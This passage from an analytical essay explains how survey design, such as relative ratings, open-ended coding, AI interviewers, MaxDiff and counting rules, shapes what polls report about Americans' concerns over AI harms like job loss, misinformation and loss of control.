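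A person's relative ratings always add up to zero, so their relative worry about one harm can rise only if it falls for another. Even if five harms were unrelated, their relative ratings would correlate at about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. If everyone rates every harm, subtracting each person's average lowers all the harms' averages by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Jobs and concentration of power in the Clearer Thinking study would stay 0.06 points apart.

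Relative ratings are therefore mainly useful for comparing people or groups. Women in that study reported slightly more concern overall than men, and also more concern about inequality and autonomous weapons. Relative ratings would show whether women are particularly concerned about those two harms or gave somewhat higher ratings throughout.

Researchers who study personal values also have to choose whether to subtract each person's average rating. The abstract of *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* explains that this average matches the main dimension behind all the ratings and can have real meaning. According to *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, that dimension might reflect how people habitually use the scale, a wish to look good, or a real overall level of motivation, and both subtracting it and leaving it in can bias results. If high averages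 come from real alarm about AI, subtracting them removes information a legislator would want.

### Grouping people by their pattern of worries

Another approach is to sort respondents by their whole set of answers. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, did this with the answers of 5,255 US adults to a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024. They used six ratings of concern (bias, impersonation, misuse of personal information, inaccurate information, loss of human connection and job losses) and three general questions about AI.

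Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that each person belongs to one of several hidden groups, and that within a group, knowing a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. If 94% of a group are extremely concerned about privacy and 74% about jobs, the model predicts that 0.94 × 0.74, or about 70%, are extremely concerned about both. A computer then searches for the group sizes and answer probabilities that best fit the data. Rafe and colleagues chose four groups.

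| Group | Share of adults | Usual answer on the six harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with about half "not at all" or "not too concerned" |

Rafe and colleagues' results on the six harms suggest that their groups lie on a single scale from low to high concern, although the researchers argue that the groups differ in kind. Three of the groups, with 89% of adults, differ mainly in which rating they give to all six harms, as general worry would predict. The number of groups is also partly a judgement, since the fit kept improving up to seven, the most they tried. The model assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within each group, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related. The researchers attribute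 this partly to the six ratings sharing an answer format.

There are some hints that people worry about specific harms. In the Extreme Alarm group, the probability of answering "extremely concerned" was 94% for impersonation and for misuse of personal information, but 74% for jobs. However, the same group also rated six road hazards, including speeding and drunk driving, as more serious than any other group did. Although the differences between groups were small, they suggest that ratings of AI partly measure something that has little to do with AI.

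### Named risks and concrete scenarios

People may also rate a harm differently when a list names it than when they have to spot it themselves. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students between November 2024 and February 2025, most of them in computer or data science at a private US university. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks from 1 to 5. They also rated how risky they found ten uses of AI, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, without being told which risk the researchers had in mind.

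Students' concern averaged 3.70 for the named risks and 2.98 for the scenarios. Privacy scored 3.98 as a named risk, but a smart-home assistant that learns its users' habits scored only 3.14. The rankings also changed. Bias scored lowest of the specific named risks, but the job platform scenario, which illustrated it, ranked fifth of ten. Autonomous weapons rose from joint fifth among the named risks to first among the scenarios.

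Scores were also more spread out for the scenarios, which ranged from 2.38 to 3.45, than for the specific named risks, which ranged from 3.37 to 4.01. The reliability statistics that Yu and colleagues report imply an average correlation of about 0.42 among the scenarios and 0.53 among the named risks, so general worry seems to have had less influence when students judged particular products.

Yu and colleagues conclude that students recognise risks better in the abstract than in practice, but the students may have found some of the products harmless. The scenario for social inequality was a learning platform that adapts its material to each student, which many people would consider helpful. A small sample of mostly technical students is also weak evidence about the public. In another scenario-based survey, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), participants named a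 wide range of risks.

### Acquiescence, order and tracking

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, distorts results most when pollsters ask people to agree or disagree with a list of warnings about AI. Asking "how concerned are you?" partly avoids the problem, but some respondents still favour the top of any scale. Suppose 8% of a sample always tick the top answers, and among the rest 40% are highly concerned about one harm and 60% about another. The poll would report about 45% and 63%. Both figures are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 20 points to 18.

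Respondents may also judge a harm against the ones before it, so low-quality AI videos might seem trivial right after autonomous weapons. Clearer Thinking showed the harms in random order, which does not prevent this but spreads the effect evenly across them. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll on other subjects, also reversed the answer options for half the sample, in case people favour whichever comes first.

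Many of these distortions matter less when a pollster tracks one harm over time. If the wording, answer options and recruitment method stay the same, a habit of answering that adds five points to the first result will probably add about five to the second, so the measured change will be roughly right. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the ten-point rise in pessimism about AI in education is more informative than either year's figure alone. It still doesn't show that education now ranks higher among the public's concerns, because the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose by 14 points over the same period.

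Ratings, unlike rankings, can also show that people are worried about everything on a list or nothing on it. They can even give a fair idea of how the public as a whole would order the harms. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick compared ratings and rankings of valued qualities in the 1980 General Social Survey, a long-running US study. The two methods put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but the patterns in how individuals' answers fitted together were different. Average ratings may therefore be roughly right about the public and still be a poor guide to which people care most about which harm.

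## Asking people to explain their concern in their own words

Open-ended questions don't give people a list of harms to choose from, but researchers still have to code the answers, meaning they assign each one to a category. The published percentages depend on who was asked the question and how the researchers defined the categories.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that used both formats. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 US adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% rated them high or very high, 26% medium, and 6% low or very low, while 11% were not sure. Pew then asked the 1,515 people in one half of the sample who had answered "high" or "very high" to give their main reason.

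The table gives the main categories from Pew Research Center's full published results. The last column multiplies each share by 57% to estimate the share of all adults.

| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share of those asked | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | About 15% |
| Inaccurate information | 18% | About 10% |
| People's ability to control AI | 17% | About 10% |
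| Use of AI for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking | 11% | About 6% |
| Job loss | 9% | About 5% |
| Distrust of AI or tech companies | 9% | About 5% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | About 3% |
| Harm to the environment | 2% | About 1% |
| No answer | 16% | About 9% |

In Pew's survey, 17% of the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high gave human control over AI as their main worry, which is about 10% of all adults (0.17 × 0.57 ≈ 0.097). Reporting that 17% of Americans fear for human control would leave out the 43% who did not rate the risks as high. The 10% is a poor estimate of how many adults have any worry about control, because Pew did not ask the 43% for reasons and asked the 57% only for their main worry, so people in both groups may have worries about control that were not counted.

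The 16% who gave no answer had all just rated the risks as high, so their silence doesn't mean they had no worries. Some probably skipped the question because typing out a reason takes more effort than ticking a box. Other people gave more than one reason. The shares in Pew's categories add up to 129% because researchers could put one answer into several categories. Leaving out the 16%, that is about 1.3 categories per person who answered.

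With 1,515 respondents, chance alone could explain the gaps between inaccurate information and control, or between malicious use and job loss. It is much more certain that eroded abilities ranks first, at least with these categories.

### Why so few people name jobs

Only about 5% of adults gave job loss as a main reason for rating the risks as high, yet 71% told Pew in June 2026 that they expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs. These figures are compatible, because someone can expect job losses, and even worry about them, while thinking that AI's greatest danger is something else. Asking directly about jobs also reminds people of them, as a list of harms does.

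Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had YouGov show 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms in late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents flagged the ones that concerned them and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first, with 64% at least somewhat worried, ahead of dependence on AI for thinking (56%) and misinformation (52%). In Pew's open-ended answers, the same three worries are prominent, but jobs come well behind the other two.

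Other open-ended questions have produced more mentions of jobs than Pew's did. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reported in February 2026 that among voters who said how they expected AI to change things in five years, about one in five raised job loss or economic displacement. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer, a chatbot that asks follow-up questions based on each answer, to ask 1,184 members of its US panel what they would tell the leaders of AI companies, and 29% discussed work and the economy. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025, and 22% voiced concern about jobs and the economy.

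| Survey | Question | Respondents | Share raising jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Main reason for rating AI's risks as high | US adults who rated them as high | 9% |
| Change Research, February 2026 | How AI will change things in five years | US voters | About 20% |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | AI interview on hopes and worries | Claude users worldwide | 22% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | AI interview on what to tell AI companies | US volunteers | 29% |
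| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Worry about each of 20 listed harms | US residents aged 16 and over | 64% |

Much of the variation among the open-ended results probably comes from differences in the questions and categories. Change Research asked about change, which invites people to talk about work, and it counted worries about concentrated wealth in the same category as job loss. Pew asked about risk and had a separate category for inequality. YouGov's theme also included new opportunities, so an answer could count toward it without expressing worry. The AI interviewers asked follow-up questions, which gave people more chances to mention each harm.

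Pew's results changed a good deal in the other half of the sample, where it asked the 421 people who had rated AI's benefits as low for their main reason. Erosion of abilities still came first, at 32%, but loss of control fell to 7%, level with job loss. Loss of control is a more natural answer to a question about risks than to one about missing benefits.

### How coding decides the result

Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* combines "AI taking over" (9%) and "no control over AI" (8%) in one category. It illustrates the category with a man in his sixties who wrote that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI" and expected the technology to advance faster than anyone could write policies for it. His complaint is about slow governments, and quicker legislation would partly address it. He might not share the separate fear of losing control to the AI systems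 themselves.

Counting only "AI taking over" would cut the figure from 17% to 9% of those asked, or about 5% of all adults. Even that label may include people who meant that AI is taking over jobs or turning up in every product. So the 10% probably overstates how many people mainly fear AI acting against people, although it leaves out many who have some worry about control. The share may also have risen with later news about rogue AI agents.

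Other harms can go uncounted because they have no category. A teacher in her forties wrote that AI was taking over children's curiosity and problem-solving, and Pew used her answer to illustrate the erosion of human abilities. Pew's list has no category for children, so it doesn't show how common worry about them is. It has none for electricity bills either, and the closest is harm to the environment, at 2%.

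How researchers group answers can change which worry comes first. Pew put deepfakes under inaccurate information (18%) and scams, such as one man's fear that criminals would copy people's voices, under malicious use (11%). A researcher could merge the two into a single category for deception. It would hold between 18% and 29% of those asked, depending on how many answers were already counted under both, and at the upper end it would overtake eroded abilities (27%).

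YouGov and Anthropic categorized concerns about control differently. YouGov put AI escaping human control under "long term existential risk", which 20% of interviewees discussed, and the rules for AI under "governance, regulation and power", which 19% discussed. Pew's man in his sixties would belong in the second group. Anthropic had three relevant categories: autonomy and agency (22%), which includes AI making decisions without oversight, governance (15%) and existential risk (7%). An interview could count under several, so the share of interviewees with any of these worries is between 22% and 43%. A journalist could report the share worried about control as 7%, 22% or about 40% from the same interviews.

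The results also depend on which passages researchers code. Anthropic classified 27% of interviewees as concerned about AI being unreliable based on their answers to its question about worries. When it searched whole interviews for people who said that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, the share was 37%.

Researchers usually check coding by having two people, or a person and a program, label the same answers. High agreement means they applied the categories consistently, but the categories may still combine fears that would need different laws. Anyone relying on a coded result should therefore read the category definitions and some of the answers.

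### What people picture when they answer

Open-ended questions can also help explain answers to closed ones. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* started from two 2025 polls that seemed to disagree. In an Ipsos poll, 42% of Americans said that the benefits of AI products and services outweighed the drawbacks, and 41% said the reverse. In Pew's tracking question, 50% said they were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% said they were more excited than concerned. Second Raven, a research firm that promotes AI-assisted interviews, used one to investigate.

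On October 30, 2025, the firm asked 500 US adults whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Half agreed and 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, while others had thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Only 36% had considered any effects on society, and they raised job displacement most often.

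| What respondents considered | Benefits outweigh drawbacks | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

The gaps are too large to be chance, even with only about 180 people in the second group. People who think of a chatbot tidying up their emails plausibly judge AI more favourably than people who think of layoffs. The Ipsos wording, which mentions "products and services", probably steers respondents towards thinking about their own use of AI.

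Second Raven's design cannot establish its stronger claim that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The firm didn't assign anyone at random to think about society, and it asked for explanations after people had answered, so someone who already disliked AI may have brought up unemployment to justify a "disagree". An experiment in which a random half of the sample first read a sentence about society could separate the two explanations.

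The split doesn't explain the Ipsos result either. If a mix of the two groups had produced Ipsos's 42% agreement, about 65% of people would have been considering society, and only about 29% of the whole sample would have disagreed, far fewer than the 41% who did. The polls must differ in some other way, such as in their answer options or samples. The gap between Ipsos and Pew is easier to explain, because a person can find AI useful on balance and still feel more concerned than excited about its spread.

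People can also only describe harms they can see. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues wrote 24 short scenarios, based on publicly reported incidents, about a fictional chatbot called Waso and tested them with 960 US participants. In one, Waso suggests a recipe containing nuts to someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. In another, it answers a request for fun places to visit with a real person's address and phone number. Participants widely recognised failures that show up in a chatbot's output, such as made-up facts, but often missed failures in how companies build the systems, such as problems with data collection.

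An open-ended question therefore tends to undercount harms people don't see. Scenarios help by giving people a concrete case, but they also miss some harms. Li and colleagues left out AI's demand for resources because it rarely shows up in a single conversation with a chatbot, so their study doesn't cover electricity or water use.

### Spoken answers and AI interviewers

Pollsters have begun to collect longer answers by letting people talk. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 US adults recorded spoken answers to questions about AI in March and April, which the firm transcribed and sorted. The most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. Slingshot sells this method, and its announcement omits how many people raised each worry. Still, Slingshot lists regulation as a separate worry, whereas Pew's example suggests that it could be counted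 under "control".

The best evidence on how speech changes answers comes from a German study on migration. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,039 people to speak with an AI interviewer, type to one, or choose either. Spoken interviews averaged 609 words per person, compared with 300 for typed ones. But only 56% of those who spoke had no trouble giving answers, compared with 79% of those who typed, and people assigned to voice were more likely to drop out. Because of dropouts and a fault in matching records, the researchers could use only 571 interviews.

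The interviews revealed differences that the ratings did not. On an 11-point scale of views on immigration, supporters of Germany's Social Democrats and of its liberal Free Democrats were little more than a point apart. But social cohesion made up 19% of what the Social Democrats' supporters said about migration, compared with 9% for the Free Democrats' supporters. Two groups with similar levels of concern about AI could likewise be thinking of different harms.

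An AI interviewer may also change the opinions it is meant to record. Austin and colleagues tested this in December 2024 with 2,243 Americans, asking about immigration and tariffs rather than AI. Some people answered only closed questions. Others answered the closed questions and then had to explain their answers, either in reply to a fixed question ("Why do you hold this position on this issue?") or in an interview with a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-ups. Another group had the interview before the closed questions.

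People who talked to the chatbot wrote more than twice as much as those who got the fixed question. On average, any given reason was mentioned by 24% of people with the chatbot and 14% without it. So the share of people who mention a harm can rise between surveys just because an AI interviewer has replaced a text box.

Explaining their views also changed how people answered the closed questions. When the researchers repeated the immigration question later in the survey, people who had explained their answer to the chatbot were 13 percentage points more likely to have changed it than people who had explained nothing. On tariffs the difference was 8 points. Answers also became slightly more extreme, by 0.06 points on immigration and 0.05 on tariffs, on a scale where the distance from the middle to either end is 3. The fixed question had smaller effects in the same direction, so part of the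 cause is having to give reasons. Interviewing people first made them somewhat more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay, but did not shift views on tariffs in either direction.

Changes of this size would not make a worried public calm, but they do mean that a pollster who wants to compare concern with earlier years should ask the closed question first and interview people afterwards. The interviews still show why people are concerned and can't affect an answer already given.

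A chatbot can also sort answers during the interview and ask people whether it has understood them. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) tried this in an experiment with 1,800 participants, reported in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*. The chatbots coded answers moderately well, but they slightly overcounted some categories because respondents tended to accept the category the chatbot proposed (acquiescence). If a chatbot asked the man who feared slow regulation whether he was worried about losing control of AI, he might well say yes.

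Using AI to summarise finished interviews carries a different risk. When Austin and colleagues asked a language model to list the main reasons people gave and say how common each was, it described the reasons well but judged their prevalence poorly. For supporters of letting undocumented immigrants stay, it rated the prevalence of family and humanitarian concerns as high, though only 14% had raised them, and that of having no criminal record as medium, though 49% had raised it. A summary that calls a worry about AI "widespread" is weak evidence unless someone has counted the answers.

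Updating the AI interviewer can disrupt comparisons over time. Wuttke and colleagues wrote their instructions for GPT-4o. When they tested the same instructions with GPT-5, it lost focus and asked too many questions, so they went back to the older model. A pollster who updates the interviewer between two surveys has in effect changed the questionnaire, and would need to run both versions side by side for a while to know how much of any change in worry is real.

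Using an AI interviewer in a survey about AI may also skew who takes part, since the people who dislike AI the most may refuse to talk to one. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, treats the effect of this dislike as an open question. YouGov says its interviewees do not represent the country, because they opted in to chatting with its AI interviewer. Anthropic interviewed only people who already used its chatbot, and 67% of them viewed AI positively. Both sets of interviews help identify what kinds of worry exist, but neither can show how common those worries are among the public.

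## Making people choose or rank

A person who rates every AI harm as very serious, or who mentions four of them to an AI interviewer, hasn't told the pollster which one she would deal with first. To find out, pollsters have to restrict her answers. They can ask her to name a single problem, let her pick one or two issues from a list, or show her a few items at a time and ask which are the most and least important. They can use the same methods to rank AI as a whole against the cost of living, immigration or war.

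### Why 1%, 30% and 35% can all be right

In the autumn of 2026, before the US midterm elections, pollsters published three very different figures for how much AI matters to Americans. The lowest comes from the polling company Gallup, which regularly asks "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the replies into categories. According to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of adults gave an answer in "advancement of computers/technology" in September, compared with 30% for the government and poor leadership and 13% for the high cost of living.

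EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 35% of respondents in AP-NORC's October poll named AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. In Gallup's October election survey, 30% of registered voters called the construction of data centres extremely important to their vote for Congress.

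Differences in who answered explain very little of this. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026) also gives the same AP-NORC poll's results for all adults, which are only one to three points lower on each of the four leading issues. The higher figures, including the 35% for AI, are probably for the 925 registered voters among the 1,119 respondents, although EconoTimes attributes them to adults.

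AP-NORC also named AI to its respondents, while Gallup's had to think of it themselves, but naming AI doesn't seem to raise the figure much on its own. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 likely voters chose the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16 that included AI. Only 1% chose AI, the same as in Gallup's open-ended question, and another 3% chose it as the second biggest issue.

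| Poll | What respondents did | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September | Named the most important problem in their own words | US adults | Technology: 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Chose the biggest and second biggest of 16 issues | Likely voters | AI: 1% first, 4% first or second |
| AP-NORC, October | Judged whether each issue was among the most important in their vote | Probably registered voters | AI: 35% |
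| Gallup, October | Rated how important each issue was to their vote | Registered voters | Data-centre construction: 30% "extremely important" |

The main difference is how many issues each person could name. AP-NORC's respondents judged the issues separately, so they could call all of them important. The shares for the five issues that EconoTimes lists add up to 337%, so the average respondent called at least 3.4 issues important. In Gallup's open-ended question, people who gave an answer named about 1.3 problems on average. For most of AP-NORC's 35%, AI is presumably one important issue among several. The 1% is a better estimate of how many people would put AI first, and the 35% is a better estimate of how many might consider it when they vote.

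Gallup's 30% is harder to compare because it is about data centres rather than AI in general and counts only the top answer on a scale. In earlier midterm years, the choices were extremely, very, moderately or not that important. Both October surveys covered the war with Iran, which allows a rough comparison. The war was at 64% in AP-NORC's poll, while 47% in Gallup's rated the situation in Iran extremely important. If Gallup's stricter standard lowers the figures for other issues in the same proportion, its 30% for data centres would be about 41% in AP-NORC's poll (30 × 64 ÷ 47). Data centres may therefore matter to at least as many voters as "artificial intelligence" does, though one shared issue is thin evidence.

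An importance rating also doesn't show which side a person is on. A builder who wants a data centre in his county can call data centre construction extremely important, and so can a neighbour who wants to stop it. Opponents probably make up most of Gallup's 30%, since 72% of adults in a September Quinnipiac University poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, but Gallup's figure alone doesn't show this. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did, so a gap between the parties on one issue may partly reflect how each party's voters use the scale.

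People can rank AI low on a list of issues and still worry about it. In Echelon Insights' survey, 1% of voters called AI the biggest issue, but 43% thought it would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, and 68% supported a law that would allow only people over 16 to use it. People can also believe that AI may threaten human survival while putting the cost of living first.

### AI worries in other categories

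Some worries about AI probably end up in Gallup's other categories. A man who answers "layoffs" because his firm has replaced half his team with AI belongs under "unemployment/jobs". A woman who answers "my electricity bill" belongs under the high cost of living, even if she blames data centres. A parent worried about chatbots might belong under "children's needs". Gallup's table doesn't show how many people were thinking of AI.

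The September figures limit how large the hidden share can be. That month, 1% of Americans named unemployment and jobs, and less than 0.5% named children's needs. Even if all of them had meant AI, adding them to the technology category would bring it to only 2% or 3%. Only the cost of living, named by 13%, could include many more. But Americans were naming economic problems well before data centres became an issue. In October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, 46% named one, compared with 31% in September 2026. Probably no more than a small part of the 13% were thinking of AI.

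Gallup could follow up by asking everyone who named jobs, prices or children what was causing the problem, then count those who mentioned AI. Combining that count with the technology category would give a better estimate of how many people put AI first, and the answers would show which harm they had in mind.

The technology category is also too small to track. In July, when Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone, less than 0.5% gave an answer in this category, or fewer than six people. The monthly figure moved between 1% and less than 0.5% from March to September, a change that a few respondents could cause. The series would hardly change even if concern about AI doubled among people who put other issues first.

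AI also ranks low in other open-ended questions. In an October poll, 1,403 registered voters named the most important problem (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). The published categories include inflation (22%) and education (0%), but not AI or technology. Only 2% of answers fell under "Other", so few can have been about AI unless the pollsters put them under a category such as the economy. In July, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. The cost of living led with 15%, and AI was not among the answers that at least 4% of voters gave.

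### How the list affects the winner

Respondents can't choose an issue that isn't on the list. In February 2026, Rasmussen Reports asked likely voters which of eight issues would matter most to their midterm vote (*Questions*, 2026). The choices were the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. Someone whose main worry was that AI would take her job would probably have chosen the economy, and someone worried about data centres might have chosen energy policy.

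In March, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters how concerned they were about a series of issues, including AI. It found that 66% were extremely or very concerned about AI, up from 56% in 2023, compared with 86% for inflation, 81% for health care, and 80% each for gas prices and political divisions. AI tied for tenth with Iran getting a nuclear bomb among the 13 issues in the Fox News report. Voters rated each issue separately, so the 20-point gap between inflation and AI doesn't show how many would choose inflation over AI.

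The list also contained unemployment (73%) and the ability to pay bills (70%), both of which AI could make worse. A voter who thinks AI will take her job can rate AI and both of these as extremely concerning. If Fox News had made her choose one, she might well have picked unemployment, and the poll would have counted her worry about AI as a worry about unemployment.

When people choose their biggest concern from a list of AI harms, their answers may depend on which harms are listed and what else the poll asks. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss as AI improves. In polls that asked about each harm separately, far more people expected AI to reduce jobs than to raise household bills. Two of the three concerns that Draeger gives are about electricity,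 and the same poll asked about support for a new data centre and about paying higher bills for it, so respondents may have had data centres in mind when they chose.

Dividing one worry into two options usually lowers its rank, because the people who share it split between the two. Electricity costs still came first in Politico's poll, although blackouts were a separate option, and the two together had 53%. In Gallup's September results, "the government/poor leadership" was the largest category, with 30%. Economic problems together had 31%, but Gallup divides them into 11 categories, including the high cost of living, the economy in general and fuel prices. A journalist could therefore report either the government or the economy as the country's biggest problem, depending on whether she combined the economic categories.

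### How MaxDiff works

MaxDiff, short for "maximum difference", makes people choose without asking them to rank a long list. The pollster draws short, overlapping sets from the list. Respondents see one set per screen and pick its most important and least important items. Showing the five harms four at a time gives five possible sets. Each set leaves out one harm, so every harm appears in four of them.

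In the earlier ratings example, the payroll clerk gave jobs a 4, children a 2, and bills, misinformation and loss of control a 3 each. Suppose that, if she had to rank those last three, she would put bills first, then misinformation, then loss of control. Her choices would be as follows.

| Harm missing from the set | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Bills | Children |
| Children | Jobs | Loss of control |
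| Bills | Jobs | Children |
| Misinformation | Jobs | Children |
| Loss of control | Jobs | Children |

Each harm's score is

(times chosen as most important − times chosen as least important) / times shown.

Jobs scores (4 − 0) / 4 = 1, because the clerk chose it as most concerning all four times she saw it. Bills scores (1 − 0) / 4 = 0.25. Misinformation scores 0, because she never chose it as most or least concerning, and loss of control scores (0 − 1) / 4 = −0.25. Children scores (0 − 4) / 4 = −1. The scores recover her full ranking, including the order of the three harms she tied on the rating scale.

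The method is efficient because two choices on a screen of four harms settle five of the six possible pairs. Picking the most important harm shows that it ranks above the other three, and picking the least important shows that the two in the middle rank above it. People who favour the top of every scale can't distort the result in the usual way, since everyone must pick exactly one "most" and one "least" per screen.

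Like relative worry, MaxDiff cannot measure how worried people are. Two people who put the harms in the same order will get identical scores, even if one is less worried than the other. Each choice of "most" adds one point to an item's score and each choice of "least" subtracts one, so if the pollster shows all the items equally often, the items' scores add up to zero for each person.

The scores also depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the pollster adds the cost of health care, which the clerk considers more important than any of the AI harms. Six items form 15 sets of four, and each item appears in ten of them. The clerk now picks jobs as most important only in the four sets that contain jobs but not health care, so the score for jobs drops from 1 to 4 / 10 = 0.4, even though she is as worried about her job as before. A pollster who wants to track a harm over time therefore has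 to keep the list the same, or at least compare only the items that were on both lists.

Respondents need many screens to get through a long list. With 40 issues and four to a screen, they need ten screens to see every issue once and 30 to see each three times. Pollsters therefore usually show each person only some of the screens and combine everyone's answers, often with a statistical model instead of simple counts. This can produce a good ranking for the public as a whole but reveal little about any one person's priorities.

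### AI in Blue Rose Research's rankings

Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats, uses MaxDiff to track which issues Americans consider most important. Its presentation *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, which draws on surveys up to March 2026, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues. AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. The firm's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution*, a March 2026 presentation for a climate campaign, ranks AI 30th of 40, still below average in importance but rising faster than any other issue the firm tracks. Ten issues rank below AI in both presentations.

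AI's low rank is consistent with its fast rise. An issue near the bottom has more room to climb than the cost of living does, and AI could climb for some time before it overtook issues that decide elections. Ranks also don't show how far apart the scores are. If many issues in the lower half have almost the same score, a small change in opinion could move AI past ten of them, while passing the issues at the top could take a much larger change.

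Blue Rose Research also asked people to rate their concern about AI and jobs. In March, 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI-driven job losses, and the same share were concerned that young people would find fewer openings. These ratings are compatible with 29th place because respondents didn't have to weigh AI against health care or prices. Some of the ratings also look inflated. While 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job to AI in the next year, only 52% were concerned that one of them would lose a job for any reason. The first figure shouldn't be higher than the second, so mentioning AI probably raised it.

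Forced choices can clarify what people want from government when ratings show support for everything. In AP-NORC's September ratings, protecting workers came well ahead of promoting innovation, but respondents didn't have to choose between them. Blue Rose Research asked which should be the more important priority in managing AI's growth, and 58% chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits. Another 20% chose incentives for companies to out-innovate other countries, even if that eliminates US jobs, and 22% were not sure. Each option combines a goal with a downside, though, so some people may have chosen the first because they dislike the companies' profits, not because they care most about workers.

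For worries about data centres, Blue Rose Research used pairs. Respondents saw two random concerns side by side and picked the more concerning.

| Concern about AI data centres | Share of match-ups won |
|---|---|
| Higher utility costs for nearby families | 64% |
| Pressure on local governments to give up public land or farmland | 60% |
| An overloaded grid and power cuts | 59% |
| No long-term jobs to offset those that AI eliminates | 58% |
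| Approval without meaningful input from residents | 58% |
| Air pollution, if fossil fuels supply the power | 51% |

The 64% is the share of match-ups that utility costs won, not the share of Americans who worry about them most. Utility costs could win that many even if few people ranked them first overall. Blue Rose Research calls them "decisively the top concern", but land came only four points behind. Since one side wins every match-up, the shares should average about 50% over a full list. The 11 concerns shown average 56%, which suggests that Blue Rose Research left out the weakest ones. All 11 are about data centres, so the exercise doesn't show how bills compare with children's safety, misinformation or loss of control.

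### Counting first and second choices

Even when people's preferences are fixed, the top-ranked harm can depend on how the pollster counts the answers. Suppose 100 people are each worried about two harms. Forty put jobs first, 35 put loss of control first and 25 put children first, and all 100 put misinformation second. Jobs ranks highest if the pollster counts only first choices, but misinformation ranks highest if the pollster counts both choices equally.

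| Counting rule | Jobs | Loss of control | Children | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices only | **40** | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| First or second choice | 40 | 35 | 25 | **100** |
| 2 points for first, 1 for second | 80 | 70 | 50 | **100** |
| 3 points for first, 1 for second | **120** | 105 | 75 | 100 |
| MaxDiff score | 0.15 | 0.08 | −0.06 | **0.25** |

Jobs ranks first if the pollster counts only first choices, and misinformation ranks first if the pollster counts every harm that people mention. If the pollster gives points for each rank, the result depends on how much more a first choice is worth than a second. Jobs overtakes misinformation once a first choice is worth more than 2.5 times as much, because 40 × 2.5 = 100. The answers don't show what this ratio should be. A pollster could ask people how much more their first worry matters to them than their second, but most pollsters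 ask only for the order.

Misinformation also wins every match-up. It beats jobs by 60 to 40, because the 40 people who put jobs first pick jobs and the other 60 worry about misinformation but not about jobs. It beats loss of control by 65 to 35 and children by 75 to 25. The MaxDiff scores use the same five sets of four as the clerk's example, with bills as a fifth harm that worries nobody, and assume that people choose at random when they have no preference. Misinformation comes first in these scores because nobody ever picks it as least important, and people pick it as most important whenever their main worry is missing from the set.

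Someone choosing which harm to legislate on first could defend picking either misinformation or jobs. A law on misinformation would address a worry that all 100 people share but none of them ranks first. A law on jobs would address the main worry of 40 people and do nothing about the worries of the other 60. The result also depends on how the list divides the harms. If the pollster replaced "jobs" with "losing my own job" and "fewer first jobs for young people", and the 40 split 22 to 18, loss of control would lead on first choices with 35.

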